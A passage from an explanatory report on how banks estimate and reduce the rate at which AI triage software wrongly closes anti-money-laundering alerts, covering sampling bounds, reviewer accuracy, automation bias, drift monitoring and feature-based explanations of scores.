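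The total number of wrong closures is also uncertain when a sample contains a few errors. If 3 of the 300 sampled closures are wrong, the best estimate is 1%, or 400 of the 40,000, but the 95% range runs from about 80 to almost 1,200. The Dutch Banking Association warns that samples tend to be small, and their margins of error large, because analysts' time is scarce.

### The quality of the review

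The association also warns that sampled cases often get a lighter review, in which the reviewer may make only a first assessment or may not contact the client. A short look at the account records may use little information that the model didn't already have. If someone has disguised criminal cash as a café's August takings, a reviewer who only compares the deposits with last August's will probably agree with the software's decision, but might not if they also asked for the café's till records.

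If reviewers spot only a share *s* of the suspicious cases in front of them, the bound becomes

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*)

If 300 reviews find no wrongly closed alerts, but reviewers spot only 80% of such alerts, the upper bound on the share wrongly closed rises from 1% to 1.25%, or 500 alerts. The 80% is an illustration. A bank can estimate its own figure by mixing old alerts that led to suspicious activity reports (SARs) into the sample, though reviewers may do worse when suspicious cases are very rare.

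Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. According to *AMLgentex* (2025), investigators who see many false positives may flag a transaction simply out of caution. Veterinary scientists have a formula for surveys with an imperfect test, given in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions*, and it applies here as well. In it, *s* is the share of suspicious cases that reviewers spot and *f* is the share of harmless cases that they wrongly flag:

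share of the sample flagged = *m* × *s* + (1 − *m*) × *f*

If the miss rate is 0.5%, and reviewers spot 80% of the misses but also wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless cases, they will flag about 0.9% of the sample, and more than half of those flags will be mistaken. A quick review can therefore overstate the miss rate as well as understate it. A bank can address this by fully investigating every flagged closure before counting it as an error, along with at least some of the unflagged ones.

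### Random, stratified and targeted samples

A simple random sample gives each closed alert the same chance of selection. Of the common designs, only this one lets a bank draw conclusions about all closures without assuming where the errors are. But reviewers spend most of their time on alerts that are very unlikely to have been wrongly closed.

In a stratified sample, the bank first divides the closures into groups and then draws at random within each group. In the cut-off table from the previous section, the lower-scoring half of the 40,000 closures contained 20 errors and the higher-scoring half 180. A sample of 300 from the higher half would turn up at least one error about 93% of the time, against 78% for the same number drawn from all closures. The bank still has to sample the lower half, because the higher half can't vouch for it. It can then estimate the total by adding up the groups:

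estimated errors = sum over all groups of (closures in the group × share of its sample found wrong)

If the bank samples 300 alerts from each half and finds no errors in the lower half and 3 in the higher half, the estimate is 20,000 × 0 + 20,000 × 1%, or 200 errors. The bank can also draw a separate conclusion about each group, but only if it takes a large enough sample from each. Setting a 1% upper bound on the error rate in each of ten groups takes about 3,000 error-free reviews, or 300 per group.

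In a targeted sample, the bank reviews closures it suspects are wrong, such as alerts just below the cut-off or those on accounts that share a phone number with a customer it has since reported. This finds more errors per hour of review than a random sample, and a single clear error can prove that the model has a weakness. But if 15 of 100 targeted closures are wrong, the bank can't take 15% as its overall miss rate, and if none are wrong, it has learned nothing about the closures it didn't target.

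The Dutch Banking Association sees promise in sampling customers just below the alert threshold and extrapolating to those further below, mainly for models that raise alerts themselves. Such a model scores every customer, and so few of those below the threshold deserve investigation that a random sample would have to be enormous. The association acknowledges that the method rests on statistical assumptions and needs more work. A bank that uses a model only to close alerts needs this method less, because all its cases have at least triggered a rule, and a random sample of a few thousand is feasible. It also has a strong reason to keep part of the sample random, because targeted sampling can miss problems nobody has thought of.

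### Crime types that disappear in the average

A random sample can also miss the failure described earlier, in which a model closes every alert about human trafficking and still has excellent overall recall. If the 40,000 closures include 100 such alerts, a random sample of 300 will contain none of them about 47% of the time. If it contains only one, the error will look like an isolated mistake.

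The Dutch Banking Association suggests three ways to check a model's coverage of each risk. The bank can count how many of the model's features relate to the risk. It can work out how much those features contributed to the scores of the alerts that stayed open, using Shapley values, which divide a score among the features that produced it. And it can do the same for the alerts that led to SARs, or count SARs by crime type if investigators record the type.

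The first count is weak evidence, because a model can have ten features about trafficking and give them almost no weight. The other two are better, but they describe the alerts that stayed open. A low number may mean that the model closes too many alerts about a crime or that the crime is rare among the bank's customers, and the association accepts that these counts alone can't show which. For known misses, it wants analysts to assign each case to a type of crime themselves. The model gave these cases low scores because it didn't pick up the behaviour, so analysts can't rely on its explanation of the score.

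With a triage model, the bank can run a more direct test, because every closed alert still carries the name of the rule that raised it. The bank can group the closed alerts by rule and sample each group. If 250 of them came from a rule aimed at trafficking, reviewers can check all 250 and don't need a statistical bound. Rules don't match crimes neatly (a cash rule may flag both drug dealers and tax evaders), so the bank should also have reviewers record what kind of crime they suspect.

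### Customers who get too little attention

An average can hide differences between groups of customers in the same way. Most discussion of fairness in this field concerns people who attract too many alerts. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of international students and temporary residents, who often have new accounts and send money across borders for good reasons. The Dutch Banking Association's two example fairness measures also address this harm. Alert volume parity compares each group's share of alerts with its share of customers, and false positive rate parity checks whether some groups get more false positives than others.

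An alert may also protect the customer it concerns. A sudden series of large transfers from a pensioner's account may mean that someone is defrauding her, and if the software closes the alert, she loses the money. Suppose pensioners account for 10,000 of the bank's alerts, of which 500 deserve investigation. The software wrongly closes 100 of those 500, and 100 of the 4,500 alerts about other customers that deserve investigation. Recall is then 80% for pensioners and 98% for everyone else. If the software keeps open 58% of the harmless alerts in both groups, it passes a test of false positive rate parity, even though it is nine times as likely to close an alert that deserves investigation when the customer is a pensioner.

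Most measures overlook this for understandable reasons. Wrongly suspected customers are identifiable and have a grievance, and anti-discrimination law is largely about people whom an institution treats with undue suspicion. Unwanted alerts are also much easier to count, because analysts have reviewed them, whereas counting customers the bank failed to protect requires labels for closed alerts. Most methods for building fair models make no adjustment for selective labels, according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. Some measures do count misses. Equalised odds, a technique on the Dutch Banking Association's list, trains a model to have similar recall and similar false positive rates across groups. But the model learns from past labels, so it can't correct for crimes against pensioners that earlier analysts overlooked.

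Sampling each group separately avoids this problem. In the example, the software closes about 4,080 pensioners' alerts, and a random sample of 300 of them would contain about seven errors. A random sample of 300 from all 40,000 closures would include only about 31 pensioners' alerts, with less than one error among them on average.

If the bank corrects the imbalance by lowering the cut-off for pensioners, it will protect more of them from fraud but also question more of them about gifts to their grandchildren. The Dutch Banking Association notes that a bank may not be able to satisfy every fairness measure at once. The bank may also not know which customers belong to some groups, because EU data protection law generally prohibits the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, with narrow exceptions. But it usually has customers' ages on file, so it can identify pensioners.

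### Side-by-side runs and old reports

The cheapest way for a bank to find wrong closures is to test the software before it closes any alerts. In a parallel run, the triage model scores each alert and records what it would have closed, while analysts, who don't see the score, review every alert as before. In three months at the imagined bank, the model would mark about 10,000 alerts for closure. The analysts would find about 50 of them worth investigating, which would put the miss rate between roughly 0.4% and 0.7%. No sample of later closures that the bank could afford to review will be as informative, although the result still depends on the analysts' judgement.

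The Dutch Banking Association argues that parallel runs shouldn't be required by default when a bank moves from rules to learned models. It wants everyone involved to agree in advance on what evidence is needed. It calls a standard of "no SAR left behind" unrealistic, because a new system can miss some cases that the old one caught and still find more overall. That argument is fair when a bank replaces one way of raising alerts with another, but less convincing for automatic closure, where the new system can't find anything the rules missed. Any gain in detection has to come from what analysts do with the time they save. A parallel run also has few drawbacks for the bank beyond delaying those time savings, since its staff are reviewing the alerts anyway.

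A quicker check is to replay old cases. The bank runs the model on past alerts that led to SARs and counts how many it would have kept open. If it keeps 2,058 of last year's 2,100, the result is 98%. The Dutch Banking Association calls this partial recall, since it covers only the suspicious activity that somebody caught. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. A high score on old SARs therefore can't establish that a model is good. The test is still useful to run first, because the bank can reject a model that would have closed a tenth of the alerts behind its past SARs without doing any further sampling.

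After launch, the bank can keep comparing the number of SARs with the number under the old process. If SARs from trade alerts halve in the month after the software starts closing those alerts, somebody should review the closures, even if the total number of SARs has barely changed.

### When the world moves away from the model

A model's miss rate can rise even if nobody changes the model, because customers' habits change, new payment services appear and offenders adapt. Over time, more of the offenders' activity may resemble what a bank treats as ordinary. A sample from last year that contained no wrongly closed alerts is therefore weaker evidence about this year's closures, and the bank has to keep sampling for as long as the software closes alerts.

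Banks distinguish data drift, a change in the transactions coming in, from model drift, a decline in the model's performance. Data drift is easier to watch because it needs no labels. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares how alerts are spread across score bands now with how they were spread at launch:

index = sum over all bands of (share now − share at launch) × ln(share now ÷ share at launch)

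Suppose the software closed 40% of a bank's 100,000 yearly alerts at launch and now closes 50% with the same cut-off. If the scores are split into two bands, one on each side of the cut-off, the population stability index is about 0.04. A common rule of thumb treats anything under 0.1 as stable, yet the bank is closing 10,000 more alerts a year. Using more bands might show a larger change, but the bank should also track the number of closures for each rule and customer group.

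The Dutch Banking Association recommends that a bank treat a breach of its drift limit only as a reason to investigate, because the cause may be harmless, such as the December shopping season. A drift limit can also miss offenders, which matters more for closed alerts. If offenders learn to imitate ordinary customers, their transactions will cause no visible drift, and only an investigation of closed alerts can reveal them.

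US bank supervisors take a similar view of models in general. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is not binding, describes comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes as part of validation, along with continued monitoring for changes in clients and activities. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't directly cover an AI agent that closes alerts. Sampling works just as well for such an agent, because it requires only a list of closures. But if the bank rewrites the agent's instructions or the vendor replaces the underlying language model, earlier samples don't show how the changed agent performs, so the bank has to restart its count of clean reviews.

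### News from outside the bank

Occasionally the bank learns about a mistake from someone else. The police may ask for records of an account, or another bank may report that stolen money went there. The bank can then look up every alert it closed on that account and judge which ones a competent investigator would have escalated. These outside reports can expose a crime that the bank's own reviewers would also have missed.

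Such cases are too few and too unrepresentative to give a miss rate. They reflect what the police chose to pursue, and they arrive late. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) notes that official investigations can take months, and according to *AMLgentex*, banks rarely hear promptly even of a conviction. A bank can learn a good deal from each case it hears about, but it can infer almost nothing about its closures from a year without any.

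### Published miss rates

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published miss rate for alerts closed by a learned model or an AI agent in live use at a bank. The Hong Kong bank described by the HKMA tracks the percentage of alerts its system wrongly discounts, but the regulator's report doesn't give the figure. The Dutch Banking Association describes random checks on closed alerts without giving results.

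The closest research figure comes from the test by Eddin and colleagues described earlier, which would imply a miss rate of about 0.65% at the imagined bank. But the test relied on one bank's old labels, so it counted closing a suspicious account as correct if the bank's investigators had overlooked it.

Enforcement cases provide some figures from live systems, but authorities pick these cases because something has gone wrong, so the figures do not fairly represent automatic closure in general. Banks whose closures are mostly sound could help correct this bias by publishing how many alerts they closed, how many they sampled at random, how thorough the reviews were and how many errors they found. Offenders could not learn from this information which behaviour escapes notice.

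## Do human reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

A bank can check a sample of closed alerts to estimate how many its software got wrong. It might also prevent the mistakes by having a person look at each alert before it closes. FIS and Amalgamated Bank promise this safeguard for their agent, but it works only if people can spot an occasional bad proposal in a long run of good ones. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures this for money-laundering alerts, so the evidence has to come from interviews at one bank and from experiments with fraud analysts, security staff, doctors and members of the public.

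### Four places to put a person

In the most cautious arrangement, an analyst confirms every closure. Suppose the software proposes to close the café owner's alert because the deposits match last August's. The analyst can refuse if she knows the café was shut for building work this August. Only this arrangement gives a person the chance to stop every wrong closure before it takes effect. But the analyst has to recognise the mistake. If a trade payment looks ordinary without its invoices, she will probably agree with the software.

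A bank can instead let the software close alerts and have people check a sample afterwards. Sampling is good at exposing patterns. If several wrong closures in the sample came from the same trafficking rule, the bank can reopen every alert that rule raised. But sampling does little to catch isolated mistakes. The imagined bank closes 40,000 alerts a year and gets 200 of them wrong, so a sample of 300 per quarter would include about six of the 200 over the year.

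People can also review only the uncertain cases. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online merchant that works this way. Software approves the orders with low fraud scores, about 82% of the total, and declines the 3% with the highest. Analysts review the orders in between, plus some picked out by special rules. A bank could similarly send its analysts the alerts just below the cut-off. Analysts would then spend their time where the score is least decisive, but nobody would see the alerts that the model wrongly scores far below the cut-off, including those about a launderer who has learned to imitate an ordinary shop.

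Finally, a separate team can audit the system, examining its data, labels and thresholds more than individual customers. If a data feed breaks and half of all cash deposits vanish from the records, an analyst working from those records has no reason to object to a closure, but a team that watches the totals would notice the drop at once. That team could not tell, however, whether the café owner's alert should be closed.

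Audits and samples also depend on somebody acting on the results, and Merrill Lynch took more than three years to act on its own.

### A European bank that tried two designs

Julie Gerlings and Ioanna Constantiou of Copenhagen Business School studied an unnamed European bank while it tested two uses of a triage model. Their paper, *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, draws on 23 interviews from August 2020 to August 2021 with developers, model validators, investigators and managers. Gerlings also attended meetings and observed the daily work.

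The bank ran its transactions through 70 to 100 rules. A random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, then gave each alert from some of the simpler rules a score from 1 to 100.

In one design, the software closed the lowest-scoring alerts, within the bank's risk appetite, and investigators never saw them. A dedicated team checked the closures, and a separate unit validated the model. The investigators' workload fell by about 20%. One investigator welcomed this because alerts arrived in batches, and the bank risked needing many people for the first 10 to 12 days of the month and then having no work for them. The same investigator thought the main risk was having to reinvestigate alerts that the model had closed. The bank chose not to show investigators the model, although they had said they would like to understand it better.

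In the other design, the software scored alerts but closed none. Planners used the scores to assign the riskiest alerts first, and investigators saw each alert's priority (high, medium or low) before they decided. One investigator said the label "influences me quite a bit" and that a high-priority label made them take an alert more seriously. Another thought the score might help some colleagues and bias others. One planner didn't know what a low score meant and couldn't recall any document that explained it. Gerlings and Constantiou concluded that investigators might put little effort into low-scoring alerts, and suggested either hiding the score or explaining it better.

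In the design with visible scores, a person decides every alert, which in principle gives people more control, but that person starts with a score they can't interpret. The dedicated team in the other design knew that its job was to look for the model's mistakes.

This evidence comes from interviews at one bank and doesn't measure accuracy. Gerlings and Constantiou don't report how many errors the dedicated team found or how decisions made with the score compared with those made without it. An investigator who follows an accurate score may make better decisions. The researchers also found no lack of trust in the model among investigators or planners, but this is reassuring only if the model is reliable.

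### The price of confirming every closure

Suppose the imagined bank asks its analysts to confirm all 40,000 proposed closures. At 20 minutes each, FinCEN's average for reviewing a case, the work takes about 13,300 hours a year, enough for eight full-time analysts, and the software saves the bank little or nothing. At one minute each, it takes about 670 hours, less than half of one analyst's year.

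With a miss rate of 0.5%, one proposal in 200 is wrong, so an analyst who approved everything unread would be right 99.5% of the time. An analyst who spends a minute on each proposal will see a wrong one about every three hours and 20 minutes, or about every 67 hours (nearly two working weeks) at 20 minutes each.

The table compares four ways to spend the analysts' time. It assumes that analysts spot 80% of wrong closures in a full review and 20% in a one-minute look, and that 2% of the 2,000 closures nearest the cut-off are wrong. All three percentages are invented.

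| Review | Alerts read | Hours | Wrong closures among them | Wrong closures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every closure, 20 minutes each | 40,000 | 13,300 | 200 | 160 |
| Every closure, one minute each | 40,000 | 670 | 200 | 40 |
| The 2,000 nearest the cut-off, 20 minutes each | 2,000 | 670 | 40 | 32 |
| A random sample of 1,200, 20 minutes each | 1,200 | 400 | 6 | 5 |

A quick review of every closure takes the same 670 hours as a careful review of those near the cut-off, but it stops more mistakes only if analysts catch more than 16% of the wrong closures. A bank that relies on quick confirmations should therefore measure what share its analysts catch. Reviewing a random sample stops the fewest mistakes, but it takes the least analyst time of any method in the table for estimating the overall miss rate.

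Software that gathers the evidence could shorten a proper review. In October 2026, McKinsey claimed to have seen banks cut human processing time in monitoring investigations by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. A 40% cut would shorten the 20-minute review to 12 minutes and reduce the 13,300 hours to about 8,000. Amalgamated Bank projects a cut of over 90% for first-level alerts, which would leave less than two minutes per review.

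McKinsey sells advice to banks, so it has an interest in these projects going ahead. It also claimed that the agents' reports were more complete than analysts' reports when checked against set checklists. A complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion, and The Tribune gives no figure for mistakes that people caught or missed. McKinsey insists that people must assess the findings and keep responsibility for decisions. It adds that 30–50% of the agents in a network may need to work on quality checks and traceability, which suggests that the agents' output needs a lot of checking.

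McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* puts the productivity gain from AI that supports investigators at 15–20%. It argues that such tools often fail to improve profits at scale, partly because banks mostly use them to support people. A bank that accepts this argument will be under pressure to shorten the human check or drop it.

### How readily people agree with software

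Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). An analyst who confirms a wrong closure makes both mistakes.

The experiments closest to alert review involved three professional fraud analysts at the online merchant described above. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave them 200 past orders without the model's fraud score and another 200 with it, selected so that half were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the test with the same analysts, using 500 orders in each condition and the review band's actual fraud rate of 15%. They also let the analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, as in their normal work.

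| | Jesus and colleagues, without score | With score | Amarasinghe and colleagues, without score | With score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per decision | 60 | 45 | 79 | 51 |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 51% | 77% | 82% |
| Share of fraud caught | 36% | 25% | 49% | 49% |
| Share of honest orders declined | 16% | 20% | 19% | 12% |

In the earlier test, seeing the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, though the fall in accuracy was only borderline significant (p = 0.08) and the fall in the share of fraud caught was not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues blame the test's artificial mix of orders and the lack of an option to escalate. In their own test, the score again saved time and the analysts wrongly declined fewer customers, but they caught no more fraud.

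The result is only partly reassuring, because the analysts became more confident without catching more fraud. With the score on screen, they escalated 2.2% of orders instead of 5.9%, and felt sure of their decision 24% of the time instead of 12%. In alert review, analysts escalate doubtful cases to someone with more time, so a similar drop in escalation could do harm that a test of first decisions doesn't detect.

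Only three analysts took part, and they always worked without the score first, so practice may explain some of the extra speed when they had it. Employees of the vendor Feedzai helped write both studies. The analysts saw only orders with uncertain model scores. Proposed closures include far fewer bad cases and have higher model confidence, which probably makes it easier for reviewers to agree with the software. Even without a score to influence them, the analysts missed at least half of the fraud.

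A study of doctors shows the bias more directly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI across a 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. The paper reports those 38 cases as a bias rate of 7%, which understates the problem because the AI gave wrong advice in only some of the 560 assessments. When its advice was wrong, it misled the experts more than 7% of the time.

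The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 participants checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A confirmation screen can easily create the same imbalance in effort if an analyst can accept the software's mistake with one click but has to start a 20-minute investigation to disagree.

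It is less clear how strongly professionals show automation bias in their own jobs. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), many of the studies that found it used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something like their real work found much weaker evidence or none. That is encouraging for banks, whose analysts are experts doing their real work. But online workers also hurry to finish as many tasks as possible, and an analyst with a target of 400 confirmations a day has much the same incentive. Direct evidence from neighbouring fields is also thin. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on computer-security alerts, notes that few studies have tested how displaying a model's confidence affects analysts' decisions to escalate.

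### Why rare mistakes are easy to miss

People also miss things more often when they are rare, even if no software is advising them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Airport-style X-ray searches show it: screeners detect a smaller share of threats when about 2% of bags contain one than when half do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also look at fewer objects in each bag and decide sooner that it contains no threat. In laboratory searches where at most one image in ten contained a target, untrained people have missed 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

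Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the effect in simulated office work. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. An attack was most likely to succeed when only 1% of the emails were attacks. They describe a "prevalence paradox", in which better automatic filtering makes people more likely to miss the attacks that still get through.

The same applies to a queue of proposed closures. At the imagined bank, 0.5% of the proposals are wrong, half the lowest rate in the email experiment. If the developers improve the model until only 0.1% are wrong, analysts may be even less likely to notice each mistake.

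Experience may not stop reviewers from missing more mistakes when mistakes are rare. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, showed 78 people 100 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Twenty-four of the participants had spent at least a year checking identity cards at work. Mismatched pairs, which represented fake IDs, made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the total, depending on the group. Both professionals and amateurs accepted a larger share of the fakes when fakes were rare. The results showed no sign that experience helped, though a sample of 24 professionals may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit.

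Weatherford and colleagues discuss two possible causes. People may stop looking too soon, or they may start to require stronger evidence before they call something a fake. Their results and earlier ones with identity cards favour the second explanation. The difference matters for banks because extra time helps reviewers who stop too soon, but does much less for those who have come to see odd details as normal.

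Comparing faces or searching an X-ray is a visual task that takes seconds. An alert review can take many minutes and follow a written procedure that lists what to look up, so rarity may well have a smaller effect on it. In the two fraud experiments, analysts caught a larger share of the fraud when it was rarer, though the tests differed in other ways. If analysts at the imagined bank did miss 40% of the wrong proposals, they would still stop 120 of the 200 and raise recall from 96% to about 98%. Their review would be useful, provided that the bank didn't count the other 80 as caught.

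### What a good reviewer knows

People can add most where they have information the software lacks. An investigator at the European bank argued that manual work gives a broader picture of a customer, including where they live and which shops they use. The investigator wasn't sure which data the model had, but Gerlings and Constantiou confirm that it lacked some of the information investigators rely on.

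Researchers saw something similar in a computer-security team (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). Analysts spent much of their time collecting evidence from several systems, but the final decision depended on their knowledge of the organisation. The researchers therefore built an AI assistant that gathers the evidence and drafts the report but leaves the decision to the analysts.

In a bank, this knowledge might be that the town's summer festival was cancelled, so a café had no reason to take in more cash than usual, or that the address of a supposed import business is a student flat.

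A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs will tend to miss what the model misses. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud score didn't help their analysts catch more fraud because the model and the analysts were picking up the same signals. To benefit from analysts' judgement, the bank has to let them open the underlying records and contact the customer when something seems wrong.

### The work that remains, and who learns to do it

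When software closes the easy alerts, the job of handling the rest changes. Investigators at the European bank noticed that the alerts they still received were more complex.

This makes the share of work saved smaller than the share of alerts closed. Suppose that at the imagined bank the 40,000 alerts the software closes would have taken 10 minutes each, and the other 60,000 take 30 minutes each. The software removes 40% of the alerts but only 18% of the work. A manager who cut the team by 40% would leave it with 22,000 hours for 30,000 hours of work, and the analysts would have to hurry through the alerts that most need care.

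Removing the easy alerts also raises the share of alerts that deserve investigation from 5% to 8%. If the low-prevalence effect applies, analysts should become slightly better at spotting those alerts. The same effect would make mistakes harder to spot for the people who check the closures, because almost everything they see is harmless.

The effect on junior staff is harder to judge, and there seems to be no published study of it in banks. A new analyst learns what normal accounts look like by reading hundreds of them. After closing fifty alerts about cafés, she will notice when one café's August takings don't fit. If the software closes those fifty, she starts with the difficult cases and has little to compare them with. The bank may not notice this gap in her training for years. At the European bank, the senior specialists whom investigators consulted when in doubt had often been investigators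 themselves, so a bank that trains fewer investigators will later have fewer people able to check the software.

A clear summary from an AI agent may not teach a reviewer the job. *Trusting the Tool* reports that in recent research on office work with language models, people who received fluent help felt they understood a lot but learned the least. A computer-security team avoided part of this problem by giving its assistant only to analysts whose managers judged them experienced enough. It also told those analysts to treat the output as support for a decision, not as an authority.

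A bank could have its trainees investigate some closed alerts from scratch, without telling them the software had closed those alerts. An experienced analyst would then repeat the review. The Dutch Banking Association already recommends such repeat reviews for samples of ordinary alerts. The trainees would see normal accounts, and the bank would get a second opinion on some of its closures. The bank should use the experienced analyst's verdict to estimate its miss rate, because beginners will miss more.

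### Remedies and the evidence for them

Banks often track overrides, the cases in which an analyst rejects the software's proposal. This takes little effort, but the override rate is easy to misread. At an error rate of 0.5%, an analyst who handles 400 proposals a day will see two wrong ones on average, and even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to reject on about 13% of days. An analyst who has rejected none after a month and 8,000 proposals is almost certainly not reading them properly. But an analyst who rejected 40 at random would have the same override rate as a perfect reviewer and would probably catch no mistakes. To learn much from the rate, the bank has to investigate the rejected proposals and some of the accepted ones.

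A bank can measure reviewers' performance more directly by planting known suspicious alerts in the queue, as it can with its samples. If the analysts catch 60 out of 100 planted alerts, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The test cases should resemble the software's real mistakes. Old alerts that led to a SAR but that the current model would have closed are ideal, whereas blatant cases will make the reviewers look better than they are.

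Whether planted cases make people more alert is less certain. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to a search task, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only change that helped people find rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and telling people whether they had been right. People then also raised more false alarms, though a bank can tolerate these better than a hospital can, because each one takes perhaps 20 minutes of an analyst's time and harms no patient. Weatherford and colleagues report that bursts of common targets failed in tests with identity cards, and that feedback made the low-prevalence effect worse.

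Asking people to decide before they see the software's advice has more support. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remains, as the pathologists recorded their own judgement first and still changed some correct answers after seeing the AI's advice. The bank should therefore keep the analyst's first answer and have a colleague review any alert where she switches to agree with the software.

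An analyst whose queue contains only proposed closures knows what the software proposed for every alert, even if the score is hidden. Besides hiding the score, the bank can mix the closures it wants to check with alerts that the software kept open. If it combines 300 closures with 700 open alerts, about 58 of the 1,000 will deserve investigation, or 6%, compared with 0.5% of the closures alone. This should weaken both automation bias and the low-prevalence effect, because the analyst can't tell what the software proposed and suspicious cases are less rare, although nobody seems to have tested it on financial-crime alerts. Mixing suits samples better than a check on every closure, because each alert needs a full review.

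The results on protected time are mixed. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists give in to wrong advice more often, but when they did give in, their estimates were further from the truth. Extra time didn't help people spot rare fake IDs. Extra time alone may therefore do little if the analyst has nothing further to look up or has stopped expecting to find anything. It is more likely to help if the bank provides it when an analyst disagrees with the software. An analyst who doubts a closure should be able to keep the alert open with one click and pass it to a colleague, without the extra work counting against her daily target.

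## Can a bank explain why an alert was closed?

An analyst who doubts a closure will want to know why the software made it. The analyst may be asking how the system works overall, why this alert scored low, or why the bank accepts closing alerts with scores that low. A bank may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others. At the imagined Dutch bank, the developers might describe exactly how the model gave the café owner's alert a score of 2.6%, while nobody could say why the bank closes every alert that scores below 3%.

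The Dutch Banking Association distinguishes global explanations, which summarise the features that matter most across many cases, from local explanations, which list the features that most influenced a single score. A local explanation helps people understand why an alert scored low, but neither kind can justify the cut-off. To justify it, the bank needs to estimate how many alerts it wrongly closes, and management needs to decide that this number is acceptable.

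### Who needs which answer

The association's white paper lists what analysts, model owners, compliance staff, developers, validators and regulators each need explained. The table below applies that list to closed alerts and adds auditors and customers, whom the paper does not list separately.

| Who asks | What they most need to know | What the bank can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator checking a closure | Why this alert scored low | The features behind the score, a plain description of the model, work instructions |
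| Owner of the model or the risk | How the system works, why single alerts scored low, and whether the cut-off is acceptable | Global and local explanations, results from live monitoring |
| Compliance officer | Whether the cut-off is acceptable under the bank's policy | An analysis of which risks the model covers and what it may miss |
| Supervisor or model validator | How the system works and whether the cut-off is acceptable | Technical documentation, both kinds of explanation, monitoring results |
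| Auditor | Whether the bank can account for the closures the auditor selects | Local explanations and the results of past samples |
| Customer | Why the bank treated them as it did | Very little |

In the association's list, analysts need an explanation of why the system raised an alert. Only the entry for owners mentions explaining why it did not raise one. That makes sense when an analyst is about to open the alert. But if the system closes the alert automatically, the first person to ask why may be an investigator a year later, when the police have requested the account's records.

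### What a feature explanation contains

Most local explanations divide an alert's score among its features, often with the Shapley values mentioned earlier, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. The program starts from the score of an average alert, reveals the actual alert's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected score. The order affects the result, so a feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders.

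Suppose the average alert scores 5%. Revealing only that the account takes in a lot of cash raises the score to 9%. Revealing only that the customer is a café lowers it to 4%. Revealing both leaves it at 5%, because cafés normally take in a lot of cash. If the program reveals the cash first, the cash adds 4 points and the café subtracts 4. If it reveals the café first, the café subtracts 1 point and the cash adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, the cash contributes +2.5 points and the café −2.5.

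Now add three more features, and suppose for simplicity that they don't interact with those two.

| | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Score of an average alert | 5.0% |
| Heavy use of cash | +2.5 points |
| Several new people paying in | +1.2 points |
| Customer is a café | −2.5 points |
| Similar deposits every August | −3.1 points |
| Regular payments to the tax office | −0.5 points |
| Score of the café owner's alert | 2.6% |

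The contributions always add up to the gap between the average score and the alert's score:

score = average score + sum of all contributions

Even so, readers can easily misunderstand the individual lines. Among cafés, heavy use of cash adds only 1 point, but a reader who sees +2.5 for cash may think it counted strongly against this café. The figure is higher because it also averages in the order where the program reveals the cash before the type of business.

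Real models also have far more than five features. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a money-mule model with 280 features that the Singaporean bank OCBC uses. The system selects the ten largest contributions for its explanation. Across 400 customers, the 15 most influential features made up only about 46% of the total size of all contributions, so a short list can leave out much of what determined a score. The Dutch Banking Association reports that some banks group related features, so that an analyst reads "abnormal cash patterns over the last three months" instead of a standard deviation.

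A low score can be harder to explain than a high one. In the association's sample explanation, cash paid in over three months accounts for 80% of a score of 0.97, and an analyst can check those deposits. But an alert may score low mainly because nothing raised its score. The explanation is then a list of things that are absent, such as transfers to high-risk countries, so the analyst has no particular transaction to check.

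### Reasons about a group and reasons about one customer

A list of contributions shows how the model calculated the score, but it does not show that the café owner earned the money lawfully. The August pattern lowered the score because analysts had usually closed alerts with that pattern before. Someone who laundered cash through the café every August would get the same 3.1-point reduction. If the scores are accurate, about 26 in 1,000 alerts with this score deserve investigation, and the table does not show whether this is one of them.

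An investigator can note a reason that applies only to this deposit. She might write that the owner supplied the till records for the festival week and that they match the €12,000. If the records had shown takings of €4,000, she would have reached a different conclusion, but the model's score would still have been 2.6% because till records aren't among its features.

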